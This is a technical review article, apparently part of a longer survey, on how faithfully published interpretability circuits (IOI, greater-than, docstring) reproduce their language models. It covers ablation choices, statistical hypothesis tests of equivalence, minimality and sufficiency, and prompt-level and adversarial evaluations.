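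Gao and Gao kept 67 heads and the late MLP layers of Qwen3-4B and replaced the output of every other head at the final position, first with averages over ordinary text. On prompts with rare words as labels, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79. It was −0.83 when they kept a random set of 67 heads and −0.82 when they kept none, so the test couldn't distinguish the circuit from random heads or from no heads. These averages were about 2.5 times as far from the heads' usual outputs as averages over the task prompts were. Gao and Gao conclude that replacing about a thousand heads in this way gave the late layers input unlike any they had received before.

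Mean ablation over matching task prompts made it possible to rank sets of heads again, but the score still depended on the ablation method. A 79-head version of the circuit retained 77% of the margin under mean ablation (0.88 out of 1.14) and 59% under resampling from matching prompts (0.67 out of 1.14). A random set of about the same size retained only 14% under resampling, so the evidence that these heads matter is stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

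Matching was hard to get right. Their dataset stored each prompt several times with different labels, and their first resampling test took activations from the next entry. For prompts with invented words as labels, the next entry was the same prompt with a different pair of labels, so the supposedly ablated heads still carried useful information. After they corrected this, the result for the 79 heads fell from +0.49 to −0.28 nats relative to the intact model. In another dataset, the next entry swapped the two labels, so the same mistake supplied evidence for the wrong answer.

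The right reference may also depend on the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation and reports that this produces much more complete circuits than patching from other prompts. But the models in that study have unusually few connections, so they may be easier to ablate cleanly than the ordinary models Gao and Gao used. The paper also acknowledges that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which was much harder for its circuits to pass.

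Smaller circuits may be more sensitive to the choice of ablation because more of the model is replaced. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for docstring completion that had been selected using activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, accuracy was zero for a circuit in Gemma-3-1B and another in Llama-3.2-3B, but 92% for one in Llama-3.2-1B. In models without the paper's additional training, the circuits that withstood a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's connections.

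### Faulty scores or different questions?

Miller and colleagues think the right ablation depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should only explain the choice between names. A commenter on their post objected that a mean over web text would serve the first purpose just as well, since web text doesn't usually call for a name at that point. Miller's team agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

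Some of the variation in scores therefore reflects real differences in what the scores measure. In the compiled model, the circuits under zero ablation and resampling are both correct, and reporting a single score would hide the choice of what to count as part of the task. The difference between the two name orders may also be real, since other researchers have found that the IOI mechanism varies slightly with name order.

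Other variation comes from flaws in the measurement. A reference set of four prompts gives a noisier mean than one of 100 but defines the same task. Mismatched prompts and ratios with a denominator near zero also have no useful interpretation, and researchers can avoid both. Spoofing is harder to classify, because the replacement value that defines which information to remove can also add misleading information.

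How much the choice of ablation matters also depends on the method used to find components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they were to be backups on the IOI task, using zero, mean, resample and random Gaussian replacements. The score was the probability that a true backup head ranks above a head that isn't a backup, so guessing would give 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. The paper's method, which accounts for other ablated heads, scored between 0.941 and 0.974, so a ranking can be stable across replacements even when the sizes of individual effects change.

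Miller and colleagues hold that researchers should test a circuit specified by edges and positions by ablating edges at specific positions. In that test, the IOI circuit's median recovery was well over 100%, so its poor match with the model can't be explained by the use of a test suited to a different question.

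## How well do the greater-than and docstring circuits reproduce their models?

In the original test, the greater-than circuit recovers about 89% of GPT-2 small's performance. The docstring circuit picks the right answer on 42% of prompts, compared with 56% for its full model. Both tests used resample ablation, but the researchers measured different things and left different parts of the model intact.

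### Seven heads pass on a year and four MLP layers compare it

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 greater-than prompts with different nouns, centuries and start years. Their main measure was

probability difference = P(numbers above the start year) − P(numbers at or below it)

where both terms cover only two-digit numbers. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%, and its most probable answer was always valid. But a model that always answered "99" would score 100% without reading the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how sharply the probabilities rise at the start year, by subtracting the probability of the number just below it from that of the number just above it. The average was 6.0%.

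Hanna and colleagues searched for the greater-than circuit with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done, but also considered MLP layers as possible parts of the circuit. In the corrupted prompts, the start year ended in "01". If the real start year is 1741, a component that normally makes years after 1741 more likely will instead do this for years after 1701, many of which are too early.

| Components | Role |
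|---|---|
| Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 | At the last token, they attend to the final two digits of the start year and pass them on. |
| MLP layer 8 | It works mainly through the later MLP layers. |
| MLP layers 9 and 10 | They raise the logits of years after the start year. |
| MLP layer 11 | It raises the logits of roughly the first 50 years after the start year. |

Hanna and colleagues worked out these roles by examining attention patterns and converting each component's output directly into logits. The heads' output favours the start year, which would be a wrong answer, so the comparison has to happen later. They also patched the routes out of each MLP layer separately. Corrupting MLP 8's direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while corrupting its routes through later MLP layers reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the reductions were 56% and 16%, respectively.

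### The 89% test left the early layers intact

For the main test, Hanna and colleagues ran most of the model on the corrupted prompt and supplied the real start year only along the circuit's paths. Even the circuit's MLP layers received real input only from other circuit components, and corrupted input from everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which the paper reports as 89.5% of the original, though dividing the rounded figures gives 89.0%. The rise at the start year was 8%, steeper than in the intact model.

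When they instead corrupted the circuit and left everything else intact, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. This is good evidence that the circuit is necessary. It also shows that zero isn't the lowest possible score, so the 89% depends on where the scale starts. With −36.6% as a rough baseline, recovery would be

100 × (72.7 + 36.6) / (81.7 + 36.6) = 92%

A larger gap in the test is that the seven heads received input from the whole earlier part of the model, running on the real prompt. The score therefore does not show how the start year reaches those heads. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extended the circuit back to the tokens by adding MLP layers 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The longer circuit scored 71.5%, or 87.5% of the full model's performance, so including these earlier steps lowered the score very little.

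Even then, the seven heads' queries came from the uncorrupted model. Hanna and colleagues left the queries uncorrupted because they expected the heads to attend to the same position in every prompt. But the strength of that attention varied with the year, and corrupting the heads' queries and keys reduced the circuit's performance by 15%.

### Ten neurons approximate the comparison

Hanna and colleagues analysed the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. A neuron adds a fixed pattern to the logits, and its activation determines only the pattern's strength and sign. One neuron might raise the logits of late years, for example, but it can't move the cut-off from 32 to 70 when the start year changes. Several neurons with different patterns can do this together.

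In the greater-than study, corrupting each neuron's direct route to the logits in one MLP layer showed that most neurons hardly mattered. The combined output of the ten most important neurons roughly separated valid years from invalid ones, and the top 100 or 200 did so more sharply. Work was divided among neurons in a similar way in the other MLP layers. This evidence shows which years each group of neurons favours, but not how much of the model's performance the top ten recover on their own.

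How the neurons read the start year is still unclear. Hanna and colleagues found that the start years lie in numerical order along a curve in the input to the MLP layers, which could make them easy to compare. But performance changed little when they removed the dimensions that contain this curve. When they erased all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The model may therefore represent the years in order but barely use that ordering for this task.

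They also could not tell whether the MLP layers compare numbers in a general way or look up memorised lists of later years. The circuit would look the same in either case, with attention heads that deliver the start year and MLP layers that make the right answers more likely.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) re-examined MLP 10 with transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. It again found that MLP 10 was important and that head 9.1 was a main route into it. The strongest connections through that head came from features in the first MLP layer that respond to two-digit numbers. This supports the connections proposed in the circuit, but does not settle whether the model calculates the answer or remembers it.

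### The circuit also runs when the answer should be smaller

To test whether the original greater-than circuit serves other tasks, Hanna and colleagues changed the prompt and ablated everything outside the circuit. The starting number in their example prompts is 1732.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small's answer | Performance recovered by the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A war started in 1732 and ended in 17… | Larger, correctly | 98.8% |
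| A price ranges from 1732 dollars to 17… | Larger, correctly | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17… | Larger, correctly | 67.8% |
| A war ended in 1732 and started in 17… | Larger, wrongly | Over 90% |
| A war lasted from 732 BC to 7… | Larger, wrongly | Over 90% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17… | 32, wrongly | Not applicable, as the model relies on other components |

On the list of rising numbers, the model also used MLP 7 and two more heads. With these added, recovery rose to 90.3%.

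The greater-than circuit accounts for GPT-2 small's answers even when they are wrong, so it describes what the model does rather than what the task requires. It is not a general mechanism for comparing numbers, because the model also uses it where "less than" would be right and fails to use it for "is smaller than". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

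### Eight heads find the next argument in a docstring

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described the docstring circuit in 2023. They chose the task because the four-layer model could do it and a similar three-layer model could not. On simple prompts, the four-layer model answered correctly about 75% of the time, but it could have done so by finding the last documented argument in the function definition and predicting the one after it, by counting the docstring's lines, or by ruling out arguments that the docstring had already covered.

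They isolated the matching method by adding arguments to the definition, as in this example:

`def save(self, mode, owner, name, size, path, date): """Save a file. :param name: its title :param size: in bytes :param`

The answer is still "path". Counting lines would now give "name", because this is the third line and "name" is the third argument after "self". Ruling out documented arguments would leave four candidates. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model also counts lines to some extent, so their circuit covers only one of the methods the model uses on the simpler prompts.

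The matching method has three steps:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 carries it on to "path". The position of "path" now holds a record of the argument before it.
2. At the final "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends to the token that followed the previous "param", which is "size", and copies information about it to the end of the prompt.
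3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the two copies of this information to find "path" in the definition, and raise its logit.

The other four heads support these steps. Head 0.5 mostly re-encodes the current token, and head 0.2 seems to supply the previous-token information that head 1.4 needs for induction. Head 0.4 provides positional information that helps head 1.4 choose the latest docstring line. Head 1.2 makes heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend less to names in the docstring, from which they might otherwise copy "size" again.

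Heimersheim and Janiak had direct evidence that head 1.4 has two functions. In short test sequences, it behaved like an induction head after some tokens and attended to recent tokens after others. It showed many more attention patterns on ordinary training text, so the labels "induction head" and "previous-token head" describe it only within the docstring template.

### The docstring score depends on the ceiling

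For their final test, Heimersheim and Janiak resampled every head outside the circuit and counted how often the right argument won.

| Heads left intact | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17% |
| The eight circuit heads | 42% |
| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads and 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without heads 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The docstring circuit's 42% accuracy is 75% of the full model's 56%. But guessing alone scores 17%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the recovery to 25/39, or 64%. Recovery is lower still if the circuit is meant to explain everything that helps the model. The circuit leaves out heads 0.0 and 2.2, which reduce the model's accuracy, so a circuit with all the helpful heads could be expected to reach about 72%. Compared with that figure, again after subtracting the score for guessing, the circuit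 recovers 25/55, or 45%. Heimersheim and Janiak described it as recovering up to half of the model's performance.

The 11-head version scores 58%, almost the same as the full model. But this version leaves out the two harmful heads, and when they are also removed from the model, the model scores 14 percentage points higher than the 11-head version. The 11-head version must therefore lack some helpful components too, but leaving out the harmful heads raises its score enough to hide this.

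### Restricting the circuit to its stated positions lowers the score

Heimersheim and Janiak traced connections between heads at particular token positions, but their final test kept whole heads intact at every position. Miller and colleagues therefore rescored the docstring circuit with the same variations they tried on the IOI circuit.

When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the docstring circuit did significantly better with means than with resampling. They think Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit significantly less if they had resampled edges, and might have trusted it more if they had replaced them with means. As with the sports-facts circuit, resampling can introduce evidence for a wrong answer, here another argument name.

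Restricting the circuit to its stated positions is more damaging to the original account. It lowered the score with both node and edge ablation, which suggests that the circuit's heads do a significant part of the necessary computation at positions the account leaves out. The original 42% score includes this computation because those heads ran intact at every position, so it supports the list of heads better than it supports the three-step explanation.

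Heimersheim and Janiak left some of the circuit's positions unspecified, according to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for software that reproduces the circuit. In those cases the software includes every position from the first matched argument in the definition to the final "param". Including so many positions makes it less likely that gaps in the description alone explain the low scores, although a misreading of a stated position could still contribute.

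### Why rigid templates and small models help

The two original tests demanded different things of their circuits.

| | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 7 heads and 4 MLP layers | 8 heads |
| Ablated | Paths outside the circuit | Whole heads outside the circuit |
| Left intact | Everything that feeds the seven heads | The eight heads at every position |
| Measure | Probability difference | Share of right answers |
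| Full model | 81.7% | 56% |
| Circuit | 72.7% | 42% |

The greater-than test was stricter about connections, because it also corrupted what the circuit's MLP layers received from other components, but it was less strict about the early layers. The docstring test ablated heads in all four layers but did not measure whether the remaining heads communicated as the account describes.

Rigid templates made both tests easier to pass. As in the IOI test, the ablated components still carry information about what kind of token comes next, so the circuit only has to choose among the candidates. The relevant words also play the same grammatical role every time, so one route through the model can work for every prompt. A circuit tested on one template can omit components that the model might need in ordinary text to recognise a duration in a differently worded sentence or match arguments across a longer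 function.

A high score is also easier to reach in a small model. The docstring model has 32 heads and no MLP layers, so its eight-head circuit leaves a quarter of the heads intact. Fewer components could make unexplained contributions, and Heimersheim and Janiak could check every head at every position. Their circuit still scored only modestly, which is a reason not to assume that the same approach would explain a larger model more completely.

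### Retests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tested the scoring of these circuits more than their explanations. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 235-edge version of the greater-than circuit and a 24-edge version of the docstring circuit. They made altered copies of each by swapping some of its edges for the same number from outside the circuit. They then compared each copy with the original to see which was closer to the full model by KL divergence and which gave better answers on new prompts. They counted an answer as better if it gave a valid year for greater-than, or if it agreed with the model for docstrings.

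| Ablation used for the KL score | Greater-than: score prefers the worse circuit | Docstring: score prefers the worse circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| Zero | 55.6% | 29.3% |

Under zero ablation, the better of two greater-than circuits scored higher less than half the time. When the worse circuit scored higher, it gave valid years about 26 percentage points less often than the other. The comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit gave better answers. Even so, it suggests that Hanna and colleagues were right to use resampling rather than zero ablation, and that small differences between docstring scores are less reliable.

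*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) applied to the greater-than task an automatic search that could include an edge at one token position and leave it out at another. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from a search that ignored positions, and they had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Specifying positions therefore need not lower a circuit's faithfulness score, provided they are the ones the model uses. In the docstring rescoring, the positions came from manual tracing instead of an automatic search.

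Automatic searches can partly check Hanna and colleagues' choice of components. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, found that ACDC recovered the published greater-than components better than their own method did. They suggest that their method struggled because the task has many correct answers. Another possible reason is that their method adds noise, while ACDC, like the original study, compares prompts with corrupted ones. Because ACDC and the original study corrupt prompts in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

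A model can also perform the greater-than task without most of the heads associated with it. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) studied DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers as GPT-2 and was trained to imitate it. The paper reports that DistilGPT-2 retained 87.7% of greater-than circuit performance, although the smaller model has only two of the six heads that the paper attributes to the circuit. However, those six include heads 0.1 and 1.5, which are not among the seven in the main published circuit, and the paper assigns the comparison to heads rather than MLP layers. The result is therefore stronger as evidence that a smaller model can perform the task than as a test of Hanna and colleagues' account.

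## Are the published circuits better than random ones, and is every part needed?

The recovery scores of 87% for the IOI circuit and 89% for the greater-than circuit measure each circuit only against its full model, so they don't show how well a random set of components would have done. If most random sets of the same size recovered 80%, a score of 87% would be weak evidence that researchers had found the right components. Even the docstring circuit's 75% would be impressive if random sets recovered nothing.

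A comparison also guards against methods that produce findings even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. The 2025 paper lists interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

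Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the usual claims about circuits into five statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They applied the tests to the IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction circuits, and to the known circuits of two Tracr models, one that computes the proportion of "x" and one that reverses a sequence.

Shi and colleagues followed the set-up of ACDC, the automatic search algorithm, which ablates edges. Two of the four circuits they tested therefore differ from the original accounts. The greater-than circuit is a simplified version from ACDC's developers. The induction circuit is one that those developers found in a two-layer model, not the standard two-head circuit. Shi and colleagues tested the induction circuit with zero ablation and the other three by resampling from corrupted prompts.

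### What counts as a pass

A statistical test starts by assuming a null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis when the p-value was below 0.05.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40–60% of prompts | Distance of the observed share from 50% | Null not rejected |
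| Independence | The complement's scores are unrelated to the model's | HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence | Null not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing this edge has more effect than removing an irrelevant edge in over 90% of comparisons | Share of comparisons in which it does | Null not rejected for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that are less faithful | Null rejected |
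| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of cases | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Null rejected |

The first three tests are strict because their null hypotheses describe an ideal circuit. But a circuit passes unless the data show a flaw, so a small sample makes passing easier. A circuit that outscores the model on 3 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, with a p-value of 0.44, while one that outscores it on 30 of 100 fails, with a p-value of about 0.025, even though the share is the same. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

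In the last two tests, a circuit fails unless the evidence shows that it should pass. Both tests use the average squared difference between the full model's score and the ablated model's score on each prompt. With this measure, a score that is too high on one prompt can't cancel out a score that is too low on another, as it can in the ratio of averages behind the 87%.

### Only the compiled circuits pass all three strict tests

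| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Compiled: reversal | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass, but see below |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
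| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

Shi and colleagues contradict themselves about how to read these results. The caption of their table defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would make it a failure, because in their text they treat keeping the null as the desired outcome. But the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, far too high for a rejection. The table here therefore follows the text and counts a tick as a pass.

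None of the four circuits from trained models came close to passing the equivalence test. The IOI circuit did best, but the full model still had the larger logit difference on about three-quarters of the prompts. This seems to conflict with the median recovery of well over 100% that Miller and colleagues found when they ablated edges, but they got that result at the circuit's specified token positions. ACDC's set-up ablates at all positions, which Miller and colleagues found lowers recovery.

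The compiled circuits reproduce their models' scores exactly. The test counts how often one outscores the other, so it can't be applied to exact ties, and Shi and colleagues treated these circuits as equivalent by construction.

The independence test checks whether anything relevant to the task remains in the model after the circuit is removed. Shi and colleagues ablated the circuit's edges, scored the rest of the model on each prompt, and used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly those scores depended on the full model's. They then shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts many times and recomputed the HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a higher HSIC than the real pairing. The induction, IOI and docstring circuits all had an HSIC of 0.001 after rounding, but they received different verdicts because that value was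 more unusual among the shuffles for some circuits than for others.

For minimality, the researchers needed to know how much the score changes when they remove an edge that doesn't matter. They added a random path from input to output to the circuit, on the assumption that the circuit didn't need it, and then removed one of the new edges. They compared this change with the effect of removing a real edge *e*:

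effect of *e* = average of |circuit's score − score of the circuit without *e*|

An edge counts as unnecessary if the share of random edges with a smaller effect is significantly below 90%. To avoid false alarms from testing many edges, the researchers made the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number tested. A single unnecessary edge still makes the whole circuit fail. The researchers also ran a more sensitive test on the IOI and greater-than circuits, comparing their edges with 10,000 random ones instead of 1,000.

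The docstring result is uncertain. Shi and colleagues report in their main text that the circuit passes, but in an appendix they write that only the induction and compiled circuits do, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges stand out from the random ones. They also note in the main text that some docstring edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness. They explain that random edges have almost no effect in this small model, so even a nearly useless edge can have a larger effect.

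### Half of the greater-than edges are redundant

To find out how much of each circuit was unnecessary, Shi and colleagues removed edges one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit kept the same faithfulness after losing about 50% of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. In the versions that Geng and colleagues used, this would be roughly 120 of the greater-than circuit's 235 edges and 190 of the IOI circuit's 963.

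Removing more edges from the IOI circuit sometimes improved its faithfulness. Shi and colleagues attribute this to components such as the negative name movers, which push the model's output away from the right answer.

Wang and colleagues tested minimality by removing heads, while Shi and colleagues removed connections between components. A head can be necessary even if several of its connections are not, so Shi and colleagues' results don't show that any of the 26 IOI heads is unnecessary. But if a fifth or half of the connections named in an explanation make no difference, the explanation is less precise than it looks.

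Testing edges one at a time can also miss redundancy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several degrees of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, but it might still work after losing several together, as in the imaginary model with two constants that cancel. A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest of all circuits that work. This is a stricter requirement, because a subset-minimal circuit can be larger than a different circuit that does the same job.

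Checking every group of edges is possible only for very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* exhaustively checked 19 small circuits and found that 11 had no smaller working subset, while the other eight contained removable edges. It also found dependencies between pairs of edges that single-edge tests missed. These circuits came from models that were trained further to make their circuits small, so the proportions don't carry over to the published circuits, but the results show that a circuit that seems compact can still contain unnecessary parts.

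### Random circuits with most of the model's edges

The sufficiency test compares a published circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. They drew 100 circuits at each size, and a published circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass.

The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits did better than random circuits containing 30%. This is good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary, because they do better with far fewer edges.

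Outperforming random circuits with 90% of the model's edges is still less remarkable than it sounds. If every edge were equally likely to be included, a random circuit of that size would lack about 23 of the 235 greater-than edges on average, and the chance that it contained them all would be less than one in a billion. The chance that it contained all 24 edges of the docstring circuit would be about 8%. These figures are rough because the real samples consisted of random paths, but they show why a circuit with many edges can outperform larger random circuits more easily than a circuit with few. The difference between 90% and 30% therefore doesn't rank the circuits by quality.

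Shi and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare the two small circuits, induction and docstring. If a circuit contains exactly what the task requires, only a random circuit that includes all of it should match it. The two had similar sufficiency results, but random circuits were not equally likely to contain them. The researchers concluded that the induction circuit comes closer to this ideal.

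A random circuit of the same size is easier to beat. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, with randomly chosen edges in GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When each discovered circuit was just large enough to reach 85% faithfulness, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than the random one. The random circuits must therefore have scored around zero, so the comparison at this size rules out only very poor circuits.

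Geng and colleagues made a more demanding comparison by swapping up to 75% of the published edges for others. Performance on new prompts generally declined as they replaced more edges, so the published edges perform functions that most others can't. This is compatible with the redundancy in the greater-than circuit, because random replacement removes important edges along with unimportant ones.

### When removing the circuit does more damage than removing the whole model

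In the reverse test, called partial necessity, Shi and colleagues ablated the published circuit, left everything else intact, and checked whether this did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size.

| Source of the random circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

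The second comparison is harder because a random circuit from the whole model can include some of the published circuit's edges. The docstring circuit failed, which means that removing it wasn't reliably worse than removing a random selection of the same size.

Shi and colleagues then ablated larger and larger random circuits, expecting the damage to eventually exceed that from ablating the published circuit. For IOI and greater-than, it never did. Even ablating every edge in the model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This anomaly appeared when they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

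In their minimality tests, many of the edges in these circuits were redundant. This counts against one explanation they considered, that every edge is essential and so removing a random circuit containing any of them would do similar damage. That explanation would also not account for why removing everything does less damage.

A more likely explanation is that resampling only the circuit mixes two prompts. If researchers resample every edge, the model gives its normal output on the corrupted prompt. In the IOI task, that prompt contains three unrelated names, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should be near zero. If they resample only the circuit, the rest of the model still runs on the original prompt, where "John" occurs twice, and the output can favour "John", the wrong name.

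Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5. Resampling everything gives 0, a squared difference of 12.25 from the full model. Resampling only the circuit gives −0.5, a squared difference of 16. By this measure, resampling the circuit does more damage than resampling the whole model, because it removes the preference for "Mary" and also creates a preference for "John".

Zero ablation can't create this conflict, because the zeros don't come from a second prompt. Removing more edges mostly removes more of the computation, which fits the finding that the damage from random circuits caught up with the damage from the published circuit as the random circuits got larger. But Li and Janson found that much of the damage from zero ablation is spoofing, so it isn't necessarily the better test.

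Geng and colleagues call such effects context distortion, meaning that the components left intact compute under conditions that the ablation has changed. They selected 100 cases in which the worse of two circuits persistently got the better faithfulness score. When they restored some of the intact model's signals, the ranking reversed in 96 of the cases. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for the IOI and greater-than results, because they chose the cases deliberately and tested circuits that were left intact rather than removed.

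The damage from removing a circuit therefore does not measure what percentage of the behaviour the circuit accounts for. When Hanna and colleagues corrupted the greater-than circuit, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over all two-digit numbers would score about zero on average, so the negative score reflects misleading information from the corrupted year as well as the loss of the real year.

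Even without the anomaly, a large drop is weak evidence about quality. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuits behind individual answers, found that complements scored close to random for every discovery method, although the circuits themselves differed in faithfulness. A "necessity" score can show that a circuit contains something the model needs. But removing any important part of a mechanism can break the behaviour, so a circuit with half of the mechanism may score as well as one with all of it.

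### Do the strict tests ask too much?

The compiled circuits show that passing the strict tests is possible, but their models were built to run one short program. A model trained on ordinary text has many small influences on every output. It also often has several routes to the same answer, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. Even the best small circuit in such a model may be unable to pass all three tests.

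Equivalence is a poor criterion for judging a circuit that only partly explains the model's behavior. The test ignores the size of the differences between circuit and model, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The IOI circuit failed, yet in a similar test by Geng and colleagues it gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues never claimed that their circuit was equivalent to the model, so this failure adds little to their own figure of 87%.

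The independence test comes closer to checking the important claim that nothing outside the circuit contributes to the task. But the scores of the complement (the model without the circuit) can be related to the full model's scores for other reasons. In the greater-than task, a complement that gave the same probabilities on every prompt would still score higher for 1705 than for 1795, because more two-digit numbers are valid answers. If the full model also does better on early years, the test would detect a relationship even though the complement had no information about the start year. The greater-than circuit may have failed partly for this reason.

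Minimality is the most reasonable of the three demands. It requires a circuit only to leave out edges that make no difference, not to explain everything, and researchers can meet it by removing those edges. The test is still too strict, because a circuit with one unnecessary edge fails just as one with a hundred does. The greater-than circuit's failure is more serious, because half of its edges could be removed.

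## Do the circuits match the model prompt by prompt and on reworded prompts?

A circuit can match the model's average performance and still be far off on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit the same way on every prompt, mean-ablating the nodes outside the circuit at its stated token positions, as Wang and colleagues had done. The interquartile range of the recovery scores (the width of their middle half) was up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. The docstring circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts when they measured the probability of the right answer.

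They argue that a good circuit's score should vary little across a task's prompts. If it varies a lot, the researchers may have chosen components whose very high scores on some prompts happen to offset very low ones on others.

### Small denominators explain the outliers but not the spread

The percentage can be enormous on a prompt where the model barely prefers either name, because the model's logit difference is the denominator. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 0.7% of ordinary IOI prompts, so its logit difference is probably close to zero on some others.

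The extreme outliers almost certainly come from prompts where the model's own logit difference, the denominator, is close to zero. At the model's average logit difference of 3.56, a recovery of 20,000% would require the circuit's logit difference to reach 712. Such outliers are weak evidence about the circuit, and Wang and colleagues kept them from dominating the overall figure by averaging the logit differences before dividing.

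The interquartile range is more worrying, because outliers barely affect quartiles and the model clearly prefers the right name on most prompts. At a logit difference of 3.56, a range of 50 percentage points is about 1.8 logits, or a sixfold difference in the odds between the two names.

*Query Circuits* gives an example of the same instability on a multiple-choice question about marketing. It measures performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on a corrupted version, and the circuit scored 0.10. With the corrupted version as the baseline, recovery is about 215%, because the denominator is only 0.12. The paper proposes a different score:

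1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted model|, 1)

This score is always between 0 and 1, so a single prompt can no longer dominate an average. It penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. The circuit in the example gets 0. The denominator is still so small that a gap of 0.14 between circuit and model counts as complete failure.

### A million pairs of prompts

KL divergence avoids the problem because it compares the two output distributions directly, without dividing by the model's performance. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used it to find the prompts on which the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits match their models worst. For each task they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. They then ran the circuit on the clean prompt and resampled all edges outside it from the corrupted one.

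Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso first mixed the prompts freely, then repeated the test with the pairing from the original tests, in which the two prompts had more in common. IOI pairs shared the place and the object, greater-than pairs shared the event and the century, and docstring pairs differed only in argument names.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
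| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of one token, a KL divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of 55%. At 5.15 the probability is 0.6%, and at 14.64 it is less than one in two million.

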